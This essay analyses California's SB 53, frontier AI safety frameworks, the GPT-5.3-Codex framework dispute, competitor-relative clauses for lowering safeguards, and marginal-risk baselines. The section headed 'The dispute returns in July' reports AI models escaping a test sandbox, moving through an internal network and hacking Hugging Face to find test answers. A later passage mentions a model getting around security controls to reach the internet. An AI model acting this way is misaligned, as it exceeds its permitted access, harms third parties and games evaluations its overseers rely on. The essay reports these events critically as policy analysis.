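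The fines alone are too small to explain much caution. A million dollars is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just large enough to face the heavier duties, and less than half an hour's revenue for Anthropic, which was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year when Gallagher wrote. Gallagher takes this as proof that the fines won't deter violations. That seems right, but for the same reason they won't deter ambitious promises either. A developer probably has more to fear from a public finding that it broke its commitments, and from the private lawsuits that might follow.

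Two earlier cases from Gallagher's account show how wording affects what critics can prove. In August 2025 xAI published a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and argued that the rule didn't apply to coding models. Google made a looser commitment in its framework, promising new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Gemini's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google first replied that the older model's evaluations still applied, and later said it had run additional ones. Critics could challenge xAI with the MASK score alone, but the complaint against Google depends on what "material" means. The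 account comes from a group that campaigns against weak commitments, but the two companies' wording clearly differs.

A demanding promise also puts pressure on the people who decide whether it applies. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding such capabilities could have forced a slowdown. He didn't believe the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Still, a developer that wants to avoid a burdensome safeguard can either write a weaker promise or conclude that its model doesn't meet the conditions for a strong one. Critics accused OpenAI of something close to both in the first public dispute under SB 53.

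### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The dispute concerned one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety policy. For each kind of dangerous capability, the table lists a threshold, the associated risk, and the safeguards OpenAI will require. A model reaches the "High" threshold in cybersecurity if, for example, it can carry out a whole cyberattack against a reasonably well-defended target.

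The safeguards column for that row requires protections "for large-scale internal deployment" against *misalignment*, meaning model behavior that goes against the developer's intentions. It sets no other condition. The risk column, however, describes a danger that arises "in conjunction with" *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A model with both abilities might get past OpenAI's monitoring and compromise the company's ability to control other risks.

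On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had recently realized its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and that it would clarify this in future versions. It said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, but conceded that it had no robust test for autonomy and had relied on substitutes. It also conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which checked activity only after the fact, would not have been adequate for a formal report on internal deployment risks.

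*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported The Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had broken its framework, and therefore SB 53. The group argued that the safeguards were mandatory, that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, and that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, also found the wording unambiguous. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the substitute tests had shown no long-range autonomy and its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

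OpenAI's reading has some basis. The misalignment safeguards respond to the danger in the risk column, and that danger depends on autonomy. The doubt also appears to predate the dispute. In April 2025, the article *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* summarized the same row as requiring misalignment safeguards for High cyber capability, but added "probably". The Midas Project's interpretation is still the more natural one, because OpenAI stated other conditions in the safeguards column where it wanted them, such as "for external deployment", and a reader would expect an autonomy condition there too.

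The evidence about the model is also less reassuring than OpenAI's conclusion suggests. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but treated it as below the threshold for autonomy because it lacked evidence that the model had reached it. The same safety report describes "improved long-horizon autonomy" in simulated attacks, and US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning and executing multi-stage attacks. These results don't show that the model had long-range autonomy, but if OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have added the safeguards.

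In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty or public finding appears to have followed by early December. Nobody outside OpenAI has therefore settled what the sentence required. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks. If regulators accept ambiguity as an excuse, developers will have a reason to write unclear frameworks.

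### The dispute returns in July

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking ability with their usual safety filters off, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models found a previously unknown flaw in an internal service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

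Critics returned to the February argument. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so OpenAI could not easily claim they lacked long-range autonomy. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the misalignment safeguards were. Several experts also told Nolan (*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, 2026) that the models might have reached "Critical", the framework's highest threshold. At that level, OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

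The wording was again open to argument. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and build working exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. Johnston thought that a plain reading covered the incident, but acknowledged that the exploits might not have been severe enough to satisfy that phrase. A model also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal, but the framework doesn't define how new the strategies or how hardened the targets must be. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold, but promised a technical report after its review.

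In August OpenAI announced that a later model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold, and it paused some internal work on it until stronger security controls were in place. The company said its new security measures involved "substantial engineering work" and delays to research (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). This response is the best evidence in the episode that a demanding promise can affect conduct even without a fine. But OpenAI acted after a public scandal, so it's hard to know how much the promise contributed.

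SB 53 did little in the meantime. Its incident reporting duty mainly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. KQED found that the Hugging Face attack fell outside this duty, partly because the attack began in a safety evaluation. In an August 4 letter to OpenAI, several state attorneys general criticized the company for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). A class action accuses OpenAI of violating a California computer fraud law. That law applies to every company regardless of what it has promised, so enforcing it doesn't require interpreting a safety framework.

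### Separate documents for the law

In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding. On May 28, OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework and named it as its framework under SB 53. It is unclear which document OpenAI relied on before then. By July, Nolan was describing the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment. Since May 28, breaking the Preparedness Framework would not in itself violate the duty to follow a published framework, but the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies to what OpenAI says about either document.

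The two documents differ most in what they promise about the most capable models.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Role | OpenAI's own safety policy | Compliance with SB 53 and the EU Code |
| Harm it addresses | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
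| Highest cyber level | Critical | Tier 3, defined in nearly the same words |
| Response at that level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | "Appropriate" mitigations, and no deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |

The legal document is broader in some respects. It covers smaller disasters and adds harmful manipulation, such as election interference, as a risk category. But its chapter on mitigations doesn't tie particular safeguards to particular tiers. It also omits the promise to halt development and the sentence about misalignment safeguards that caused the February dispute, so a watchdog would find it much harder to show that OpenAI had broken it.

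When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it cited its existing safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as an example of the practices the law would formalize. Shortly before the law took effect, however, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements. Anthropic said the older policy would remain voluntary and would describe what the company thought best practice should be. In the same announcement, it argued that the law would prevent developers from abandoning their commitments "quietly" as competition grew.

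Two months later, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment from the voluntary policy. It did so openly and published its reasons, but SB 53 did not require it to, because the policy was no longer its legal framework. Gallagher considers the compliance document much thinner than the voluntary one, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them, and concludes that Anthropic used the law to minimize its commitments.

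Developers may also have an ordinary reason to keep their compliance documents separate from their safety policies. A company that operates in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union has to satisfy several laws with different definitions, and one compliance document is easier to maintain than a safety policy that every legislature can force it to rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a similar reason, that the company wants to keep the policy focused on its most important measures. The policy also uses "catastrophic risk" to mean threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems, a far higher threshold than California's.

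This explains why a company would want two documents better than it explains why the most demanding promises stayed in the voluntary one. A company could copy those promises into its compliance framework if it wanted the state to be able to enforce them. Developers trying to limit their legal exposure would separate their promises this way, but the separation doesn't prove that the law led them to make weaker ones. Nobody can observe what Anthropic or OpenAI would have written without SB 53. Anthropic has also attributed its retreat from the pause commitment to its competitors' behavior, which is unrelated to the law.

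Keeping enforceable commitments and voluntary goals in separate documents may preserve some ambitious promises. If every public commitment automatically became enforceable, a cautious lawyer might advise the company to delete the boldest ones. With two documents, the company can publish a demanding goal and let outsiders judge it by the result, although the state cannot enforce that goal.

### What California has still to decide

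Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that SB 53 is stronger for not prescribing specific practices, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define good practice. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), takes a similar view of the law's purpose, explaining that it lets companies design their own risk management and in return requires them to disclose evidence that the government can check and use to write better rules later. On this view, a framework that turns out to be too weak is still useful because it shows legislators what to require next.

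The argument depends on the government being able to check whether developers follow their frameworks. So far the law provides for company summaries, incident reports and whistleblower disclosures, but not independent audits. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also list how detailed frameworks should be as one of the choices the state faces at the start of implementation. That choice affects developers' incentive to promise less. If the state required every developer to name its tests and the result that would stop a release, developers could no longer reduce their legal risk by keeping their frameworks vague.

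In August 2026, a year after lobbying against SB 53, OpenAI called on California to impose fixed duties of another kind, requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. The request suggests that developers do not always want as few obligations as possible, although the rules would also bind OpenAI's competitors, and OpenAI had already started paying for similar measures. Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could form a "moat" against smaller rivals but might be needed anyway.

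The sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws called the summer's incidents a warning shot in New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it strong but that the work isn't finished. The law provides for an annual review, starting by January 1, 2027, but only of the definitions that determine which models and developers it covers. California will also begin publishing anonymized summaries of incident and whistleblower reports in 2027, but the law doesn't require them to show whether any particular developer kept its promises.

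## Safety commitments that rise or fall with competitors' practice

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own safety framework, but that framework can let the developer relax its safeguards when a rival releases a model without them. A developer that does so still complies with its framework, but its baseline becomes a competitor's practice, often that of the least careful competitor.

Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organizations with published frameworks in October 2025. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk their models add relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The wording differs a lot, and so does how a careless rival would affect each company's commitments.

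### What the clauses allow

OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. The company's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, had nothing like it. The April 2025 version has a section on marginal risk, which deals with the possibility that another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability but without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on four conditions:

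- It can rigorously confirm that this has happened.
- It judges that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival is a weak limit, because if the rival has almost none, having slightly more is enough. The condition about overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

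Under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, also assesses before a release whether the safeguards are sufficient. Among other factors, the group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. None of the four conditions applies to this assessment, so a lax rival could make modest safeguards look sufficient in an ordinary release decision, and OpenAI would not have to announce that it had lowered anything.

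In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept a narrower exception, which lets it adjust its security levels, the measures that protect model weights from theft, if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. The September version also keeps the reasoning behind the exception, describing the company's security recommendations as "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them.

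Under Meta's February 2025 framework, competitors' models affect whether a Meta model crosses a capability threshold. The framework treats a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that model. If a rival's model already makes the same scenario possible, Meta's model doesn't meet the test, however dangerous it is. Two companies with this rule could release equally dangerous models on the same day, and each could cite the other's model as proof that its own was not essential.

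Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to a case in which someone works at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would hold all the owners liable, and might treat AI companies the same way.

Microsoft and Amazon come closest to simply comparing their models with existing tools. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to what people can already do, including with open-weight models. Amazon compares its models with public research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models. Neither says it would lower its safeguards because a rival had done so.

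European law doesn't settle whether companies may reason this way. The Code of Practice appears to let them take openly downloadable models into account when deciding how well to protect their own weights, but it is less clear about other safeguards.

### How Anthropic replaced its clause

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and even then Anthropic would loosen them only in consultation with governments.

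In October 2024 Anthropic made the exception much wider. From then until version 2.2, it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. This clause was looser than the one OpenAI later wrote, because Anthropic could lower its safeguards before the rival had crossed the threshold and didn't promise to keep them stronger than the rival's.

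Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped both this clause and the pause commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises unconditionally to keep at least its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse. Security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing its model weights is now only a recommendation for the industry.

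Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's new policy reverses its starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals were lax. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals are strict or if it has a clear lead.

Appendix A of the policy sets out when Anthropic must do more because of competitors' practice. It lists three scenarios in version 3.4, which appears to be the latest and has been in force since July 8, 2026.

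| Scenario | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed while it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
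| General upleveling | A competitor uses a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, but not necessarily delay anything |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. In July Anthropic specified that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI tools. A model could therefore be very dangerous, and do a large share of the company's research, before either commitment to delay applied.

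The scenarios also leave a gap if Anthropic and a careless rival both build highly capable models in the same month. Anthropic would have no obligation to delay, because it wouldn't be in the lead and not every competitor would have strong safety measures. This would be true even if all its other competitors were careful. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing outside these scenarios too, but it doesn't promise to.

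In that situation Anthropic could continue on the grounds that its own models add little to the risk that others already create. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the policy requires both the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body set up to protect the company's mission, to approve the risk report. Anthropic must explain in the report how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected the decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to admit when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if their marginal risk is small, but the policy sets no limit on that absolute risk.

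### The companies' argument

The case for these clauses starts from the combined risk that all developers pose to the public. Suppose a careful company filters its model, but a rival releases an unfiltered one that can help an amateur make a biological weapon. A terrorist refused by the first model can use the second. The careful company still pays for its filters and annoys biologists with mistaken refusals, but it prevents few attacks.

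Williams and colleagues note that people sometimes reason this way about biosecurity. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk. But those laboratories operate under strict rules that AI developers don't have.

Anthropic's argument is mainly about pausing. If a careful developer pauses development to build safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The careful developer loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and the world could end up less safe than if that developer had continued.

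When it announced version 3, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons for not promising to act alone. One was that a single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards that future models may need. It cited a report in which the research organization RAND judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had also hoped that its capability thresholds would help persuade governments to act. But the test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case, and federal policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth.

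The argument that a terrorist could use another company's model supports dropping filters, while the argument about falling behind supports not pausing. A company can usually keep its filters and still keep up with its rivals, so the danger of falling behind doesn't justify removing them unless they are very expensive. The third version of Anthropic's policy is largely consistent with this distinction, since it keeps the existing protections and drops the promise to pause. OpenAI's clause would allow the company to weaken either kind of safeguard.

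The argument about falling behind also assumes that the company is more careful than whoever would overtake it. Every developer can believe this about itself, and if they all do, none of them will slow down.

### What a company would need to know

To use a lowering clause properly, a company has to establish that a rival's model has crossed a capability threshold. Developers find this hard even with their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. For a rival's model, the company may have to rely on public claims, which can be exaggerated or based on tests that aren't comparable. If it overestimates the model, it will lower its safeguards in response to a danger that doesn't exist. Testing the rival's model directly would help, as companies have occasionally done with each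 other's models.

The company also has to compare its safeguards with its rivals'. Rivals keep some of theirs secret, and measures they take before release may not show in a model's behavior. Two companies can also get equal protection from different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to lack rigorous methods for judging even their own safeguards, so they are unlikely to judge anyone else's reliably.

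Finally, the company has to predict that total risk will not rise "meaningfully", a term OpenAI's framework doesn't define. If a company is right 80 percent of the time on each of these three judgments, and its errors are independent, it will get all three right only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). The errors are also likely to favor lower safeguards, since a company under competitive pressure has reason to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rivals'.

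Even a company with perfect information about its rival would need to know how attackers behave. Williams and colleagues identify three conditions that must hold for lower safeguards to leave the risk of misuse unchanged.

- *Awareness.* Attackers must know that the rival's model will help them. Many may simply try the best-known product.
- *Low switching costs.* They must be able to change models easily. A model that they have to download and run themselves may require expensive computers and technical skill.
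- *No complementarity.* Using both unprotected models together must give them no extra help. In fact one model might be better at planning an attack and the other at writing the code.

The researchers rate the first two conditions as questionable and the last as unlikely to hold. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, and 60 of them know about the rival's model and can use it. The careful company's filters still stop the other 40. If the company removes its filters, all 100 can get help. The companies' argument works only when nearly every attacker already has access to the rival's model. It is weakest for the most popular products, because attackers are most likely to try those first.

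### Risks that add up

The argument is weaker still for harm that no attacker intends. Chatbots can give dangerous medical advice or reinforce a user's delusions, and the number of people harmed depends on how many use a badly protected product. If a rival with 10 million users has weak safeguards and a company with 90 million users lowers its own to match, ten times as many people are exposed. An attacker who is refused weapons advice by one chatbot can get it from another, but a rival's weak safeguards don't affect people who use only the company's product.

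Loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight, behaves similarly. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1 percent chance of causing such an event. If a second company releases a model with the same chance, and the two chances are independent, the probability that at least one model causes an event is:

1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 1.99%

The second model's marginal risk is therefore 0.99 percentage points, almost the same as if the first model didn't exist. Ten such models would bring the total to 9.6 percent. If two models shared a hidden flaw, they would tend to fail in the same circumstances, and their combined risk would be lower than 1.99 percent. But escaped models might exchange code or amplify each other's behavior, which would make the outcome worse.

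A company that calculated its marginal risk correctly would therefore have little reason here to copy a careless rival. If OpenAI honestly applies its condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise, that condition should rule out most uses of the clause for this kind of danger. But the clause covers all of the framework's main risk categories, including AI that improves itself, and does not distinguish between misuse and loss of control.

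### How one careless company can lower the others' standards

In the earlier example, developers A, B and C score 80, 50 and 20 for safety practice. If each may lower its safeguards as long as it stays just above its laxest rival, A and B can both drop to 21. The three scores then add up to 62 instead of 150, although C has changed nothing.

Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible company sets the baseline for the industry. To avoid such a race, OpenAI promised to remain more protective than the other developer. With perfect information, this promise would prevent A and B from undercutting C, but not from falling nearly to C's level. C can't use the clause because it has no rival below it, so A and B would stop at 21 unless C or a new company went lower.

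A commitment to keep stronger safeguards than competitors fails if companies underestimate each other's safeguards. Suppose companies A and C each aim to score one point above the other, but each believes the other scores five points less than it really does. A sees C's 20 as 15 and drops to 16. C sees A's 16 as 11 and drops to 12. A then sees C's 12 as 7 and drops to 8. At each step, the company lowering its safeguards believes it is still the more careful of the two.

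In the worst case, companies weaken their safeguards whenever their commitments allow it. They might not, because announcing weaker safeguards could damage their reputation. It could also increase their legal liability, since a company that once protected against a risk can't easily claim later that the risk was unforeseeable. Standards could also erode slowly, as companies make small reductions that each seem harmless.

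Other clauses only raise standards. Suppose each developer must match the best safeguards in the industry wherever it can do so at similar cost, as in Anthropic's general upleveling scenario. B and C then have to improve toward A's practices, while C's low score has no effect on A. But this clause binds C only if C agrees to it, whereas a lowering clause lets A and B cite C's poor practice to lower their own standards even if C has no framework. The cost condition also means that expensive safeguards may not spread, although the most dangerous models may need them.

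Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition can raise standards without any clause requiring it, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits tell him that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. His evidence is his own experience, without figures, but the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. He concedes that the approach works best for the leading company, and that Anthropic speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead.

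Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that pulling other companies up to Anthropic's standards is a bad trade if it also pulls everyone faster toward superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it.

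### Has anyone used a lowering clause?

It's hard to know whether any company has weakened its safeguards in response to competitors. OpenAI promised to announce any such change, so a formal use of its clause ought to be public. In 2026 OpenAI moved in the other direction, concluding in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, that its Astra model needed stronger safeguards. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones press ahead, had not yet arisen.

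Other companies could respond to a careless rival without anyone noticing. The passages that Williams and colleagues reproduce from the Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon frameworks contain no promise to announce a change. If Meta concluded that its model was not uniquely enabling, the stronger safeguards would never become necessary, so it wouldn't have to lower anything.

OpenAI's clause may also change. The company said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. No new version appears to have come out by early December.

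### Reactions to Anthropic's third version

Williams and Freund, both of the Centre for the Governance of AI, first reacted negatively to version 3 but came to see it more favorably. They compare three options Anthropic had. It could keep its pause commitment and honor it, which by its own account would have left it behind. It could keep the commitment but rely on the exception for careless rivals, which would have given it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could openly drop the commitment and offer more transparency instead. They prefer the last option, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

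They also welcome what Anthropic added. The company now publishes a report every three to six months on its models' overall risk, covering some internal models as well as public ones, and a list of safety goals that outsiders can use to judge its progress. They especially like the promise to match competitors' better safeguards and hope other companies will copy it.

But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. If a company with a pause commitment releases a model without adequate safeguards, it faces public outrage and perhaps intervention by regulators. They don't think a company would provoke the same reaction by publishing a report in which it concedes the risk is too high and then justifies the release. A real pause would also have been a credible warning to governments.

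Other people were angry. Williams and Freund report complaints that Anthropic had let the public believe its promise to pause was binding, although a footnote had included an exception for careless competitors since 2024. On this view, readers have less reason to trust the new commitments. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find this out.

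Concern about competitors doesn't explain why Anthropic promised so little unconditionally. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have committed to a minimum level of staffing or spending on its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. With either commitment, it would lose little ground to a careless rival. They also worry that other companies will treat version 3 as permission to weaken their own frameworks without publishing anything in return. If they did, the race to the bottom would begin with companies' promises, before any of them had weakened an actual safeguard.

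### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, but nine months later, on November 30, 2026, it announced that it had postponed its next model's pre-training (the first main stage of building a model) until at least January. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would last at least six weeks.

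*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable.

Amodei presented these steps as a voluntary start on the rules he wants legislators to adopt. Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it could pause whenever it thought appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. The delay therefore counts against the strongest version of the competitor argument, that no company can slow down alone.

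It is modest evidence, though, because six weeks is a short time and Anthropic had raised $81 billion from its stock market launch that same month. Its main rival, OpenAI, was also slowing down. OpenAI had paused some training in August, and in September it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security controls to reach the internet. It also said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published 12 days before Anthropic's announcement, that it had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. So Anthropic showed restraint when a leading competitor was showing some too, as one would expect from its argument about collective action. Nobody has yet seen what Anthropic would do if a careless developer were about to overtake it.

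Williams and Freund had argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should press harder for regulation to solve it. Amodei's essay partly does this by calling for a law that would block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Such a law would also bind the careless developer, so Anthropic and OpenAI would have much less reason to make their safeguards depend on what that developer does.

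## Comparing a new model with earlier or existing models

Rivals' models can influence a company's safety decisions even if its policy has no clause about careless rivals. To measure how much danger a new model adds, the company has to decide which existing models to include in the comparison. Alaga and Chen describe two options in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A *pre-AI baseline* leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming that people have only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI baseline* includes the most dangerous models already available.

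### One model, two answers

Suppose testers ask three groups of 100 novices to complete a laboratory task that is one step toward a biological weapon. Ten succeed with a search engine, 40 with the best model already on the market, and 43 with the new model. The new model more than quadruples the success rate relative to the pre-AI baseline, but adds only three successes relative to the post-AI baseline, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. The company could truthfully report either a very large increase in risk or no significant increase.

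The second result is also weaker than it sounds, because a trial this small would usually have failed to detect even an increase from 40 to 50 successes. Comparing two similar models takes far more participants than comparing a model with a search engine, so a company that uses a post-AI baseline and a small trial will tend to find no difference.

The pre-AI comparison shows how much more dangerous AI has made the world, while the post-AI comparison shows how much difference this release would make. A company deciding whether to release a model has an interest in the second comparison, but the public also needs the first.

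Another problem with a post-AI baseline, which Koessler and colleagues point out, is that it is unclear whether the baseline should include the company's own earlier models or only those of its competitors. If the company made the existing model in the trial, it caused the rise from 10 successes to 40 and can now subtract that rise when it assesses the new model.

The problem is worst for models with downloadable weights, because a company can't take them back, so each release permanently raises the baseline for the next. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with other available models can be useful, but rejects using a company's previous open-weight release to justify its next one, calling this "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

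### What company frameworks say

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) helps explain why it is hard to tell which baseline a company uses. A company judges first whether a model has dangerous capabilities and then whether its safeguards are good enough to release it, and it can use a different baseline for each judgment. In mid-2025, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to assess models before safeguards were applied, but its clause about competitors let it reconsider the safeguards. OpenAI's framework has a similar split between its 2021 baseline for biological weapons and its clause about competitors.

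Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with whatever already exists. Their baselines can therefore rise when someone releases a better model, even if none of the three companies announces a change.

The current version of Anthropic's policy uses a dated baseline in one of its thresholds. A model crosses the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would "otherwise" require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote explains "otherwise" as, for example, a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Under that baseline, a new Anthropic model can't stay below the threshold just because a rival's 2026 model offers the same help. But the footnote gives the 2023 baseline only as an example, so Anthropic could use another. The threshold for known weapons covers models that "significantly help"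 people with basic technical training, but it doesn't specify a baseline.

The policy's threshold for automated research also uses a past baseline. The threshold is a doubling in the speed of AI progress, compared with the fastest rate that Anthropic saw sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. If the baseline could include later periods, each acceleration could become the normal rate against which the company judged the next.

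A baseline of 2023 models stays fixed, which matters more than the fact that it isn't literally pre-AI (GPT-4 came out in March of that year). The Frontier Model Forum, whose members would be held to such a baseline, raises the familiar objection that a company could fall behind less careful rivals. It also notes that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper, the risk of a biological attack rises above its 2023 level even if no company releases a new model.

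Measuring a model against the world of 2023 is also difficult in practice, because the control group has to work as people did then. Search engines now answer many questions with AI. Testers can block these features during a trial, but they can't recruit people who have never learned anything from a chatbot. The old baseline will become harder to reproduce each year, and testers may have to rely on results they recorded earlier.

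### How small increases add up

The small increases that a post-AI baseline permits can add up, as noted earlier, and they compound if the rule states them as percentages. Suppose a rule lets each generation of models be up to 5 percent riskier than the last, and developers use the whole allowance every time:

risk after *n* generations = starting risk × 1.05ⁿ

After twenty generations the risk is about 2.65 times what it was at the start, even though every model passed. With a new generation every three months, this would take five years.

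If the regulator instead compared every model with the first one and allowed a total increase of 25 percent, the fifth generation would fail. The table shows how the result depends on the size of the permitted step.

| Permitted increase per generation | Risk after 10 generations | Risk after 20 generations | First generation to exceed the start by 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.22 times | 1.49 times | 12th |
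| 5% | 1.63 times | 2.65 times | 5th |
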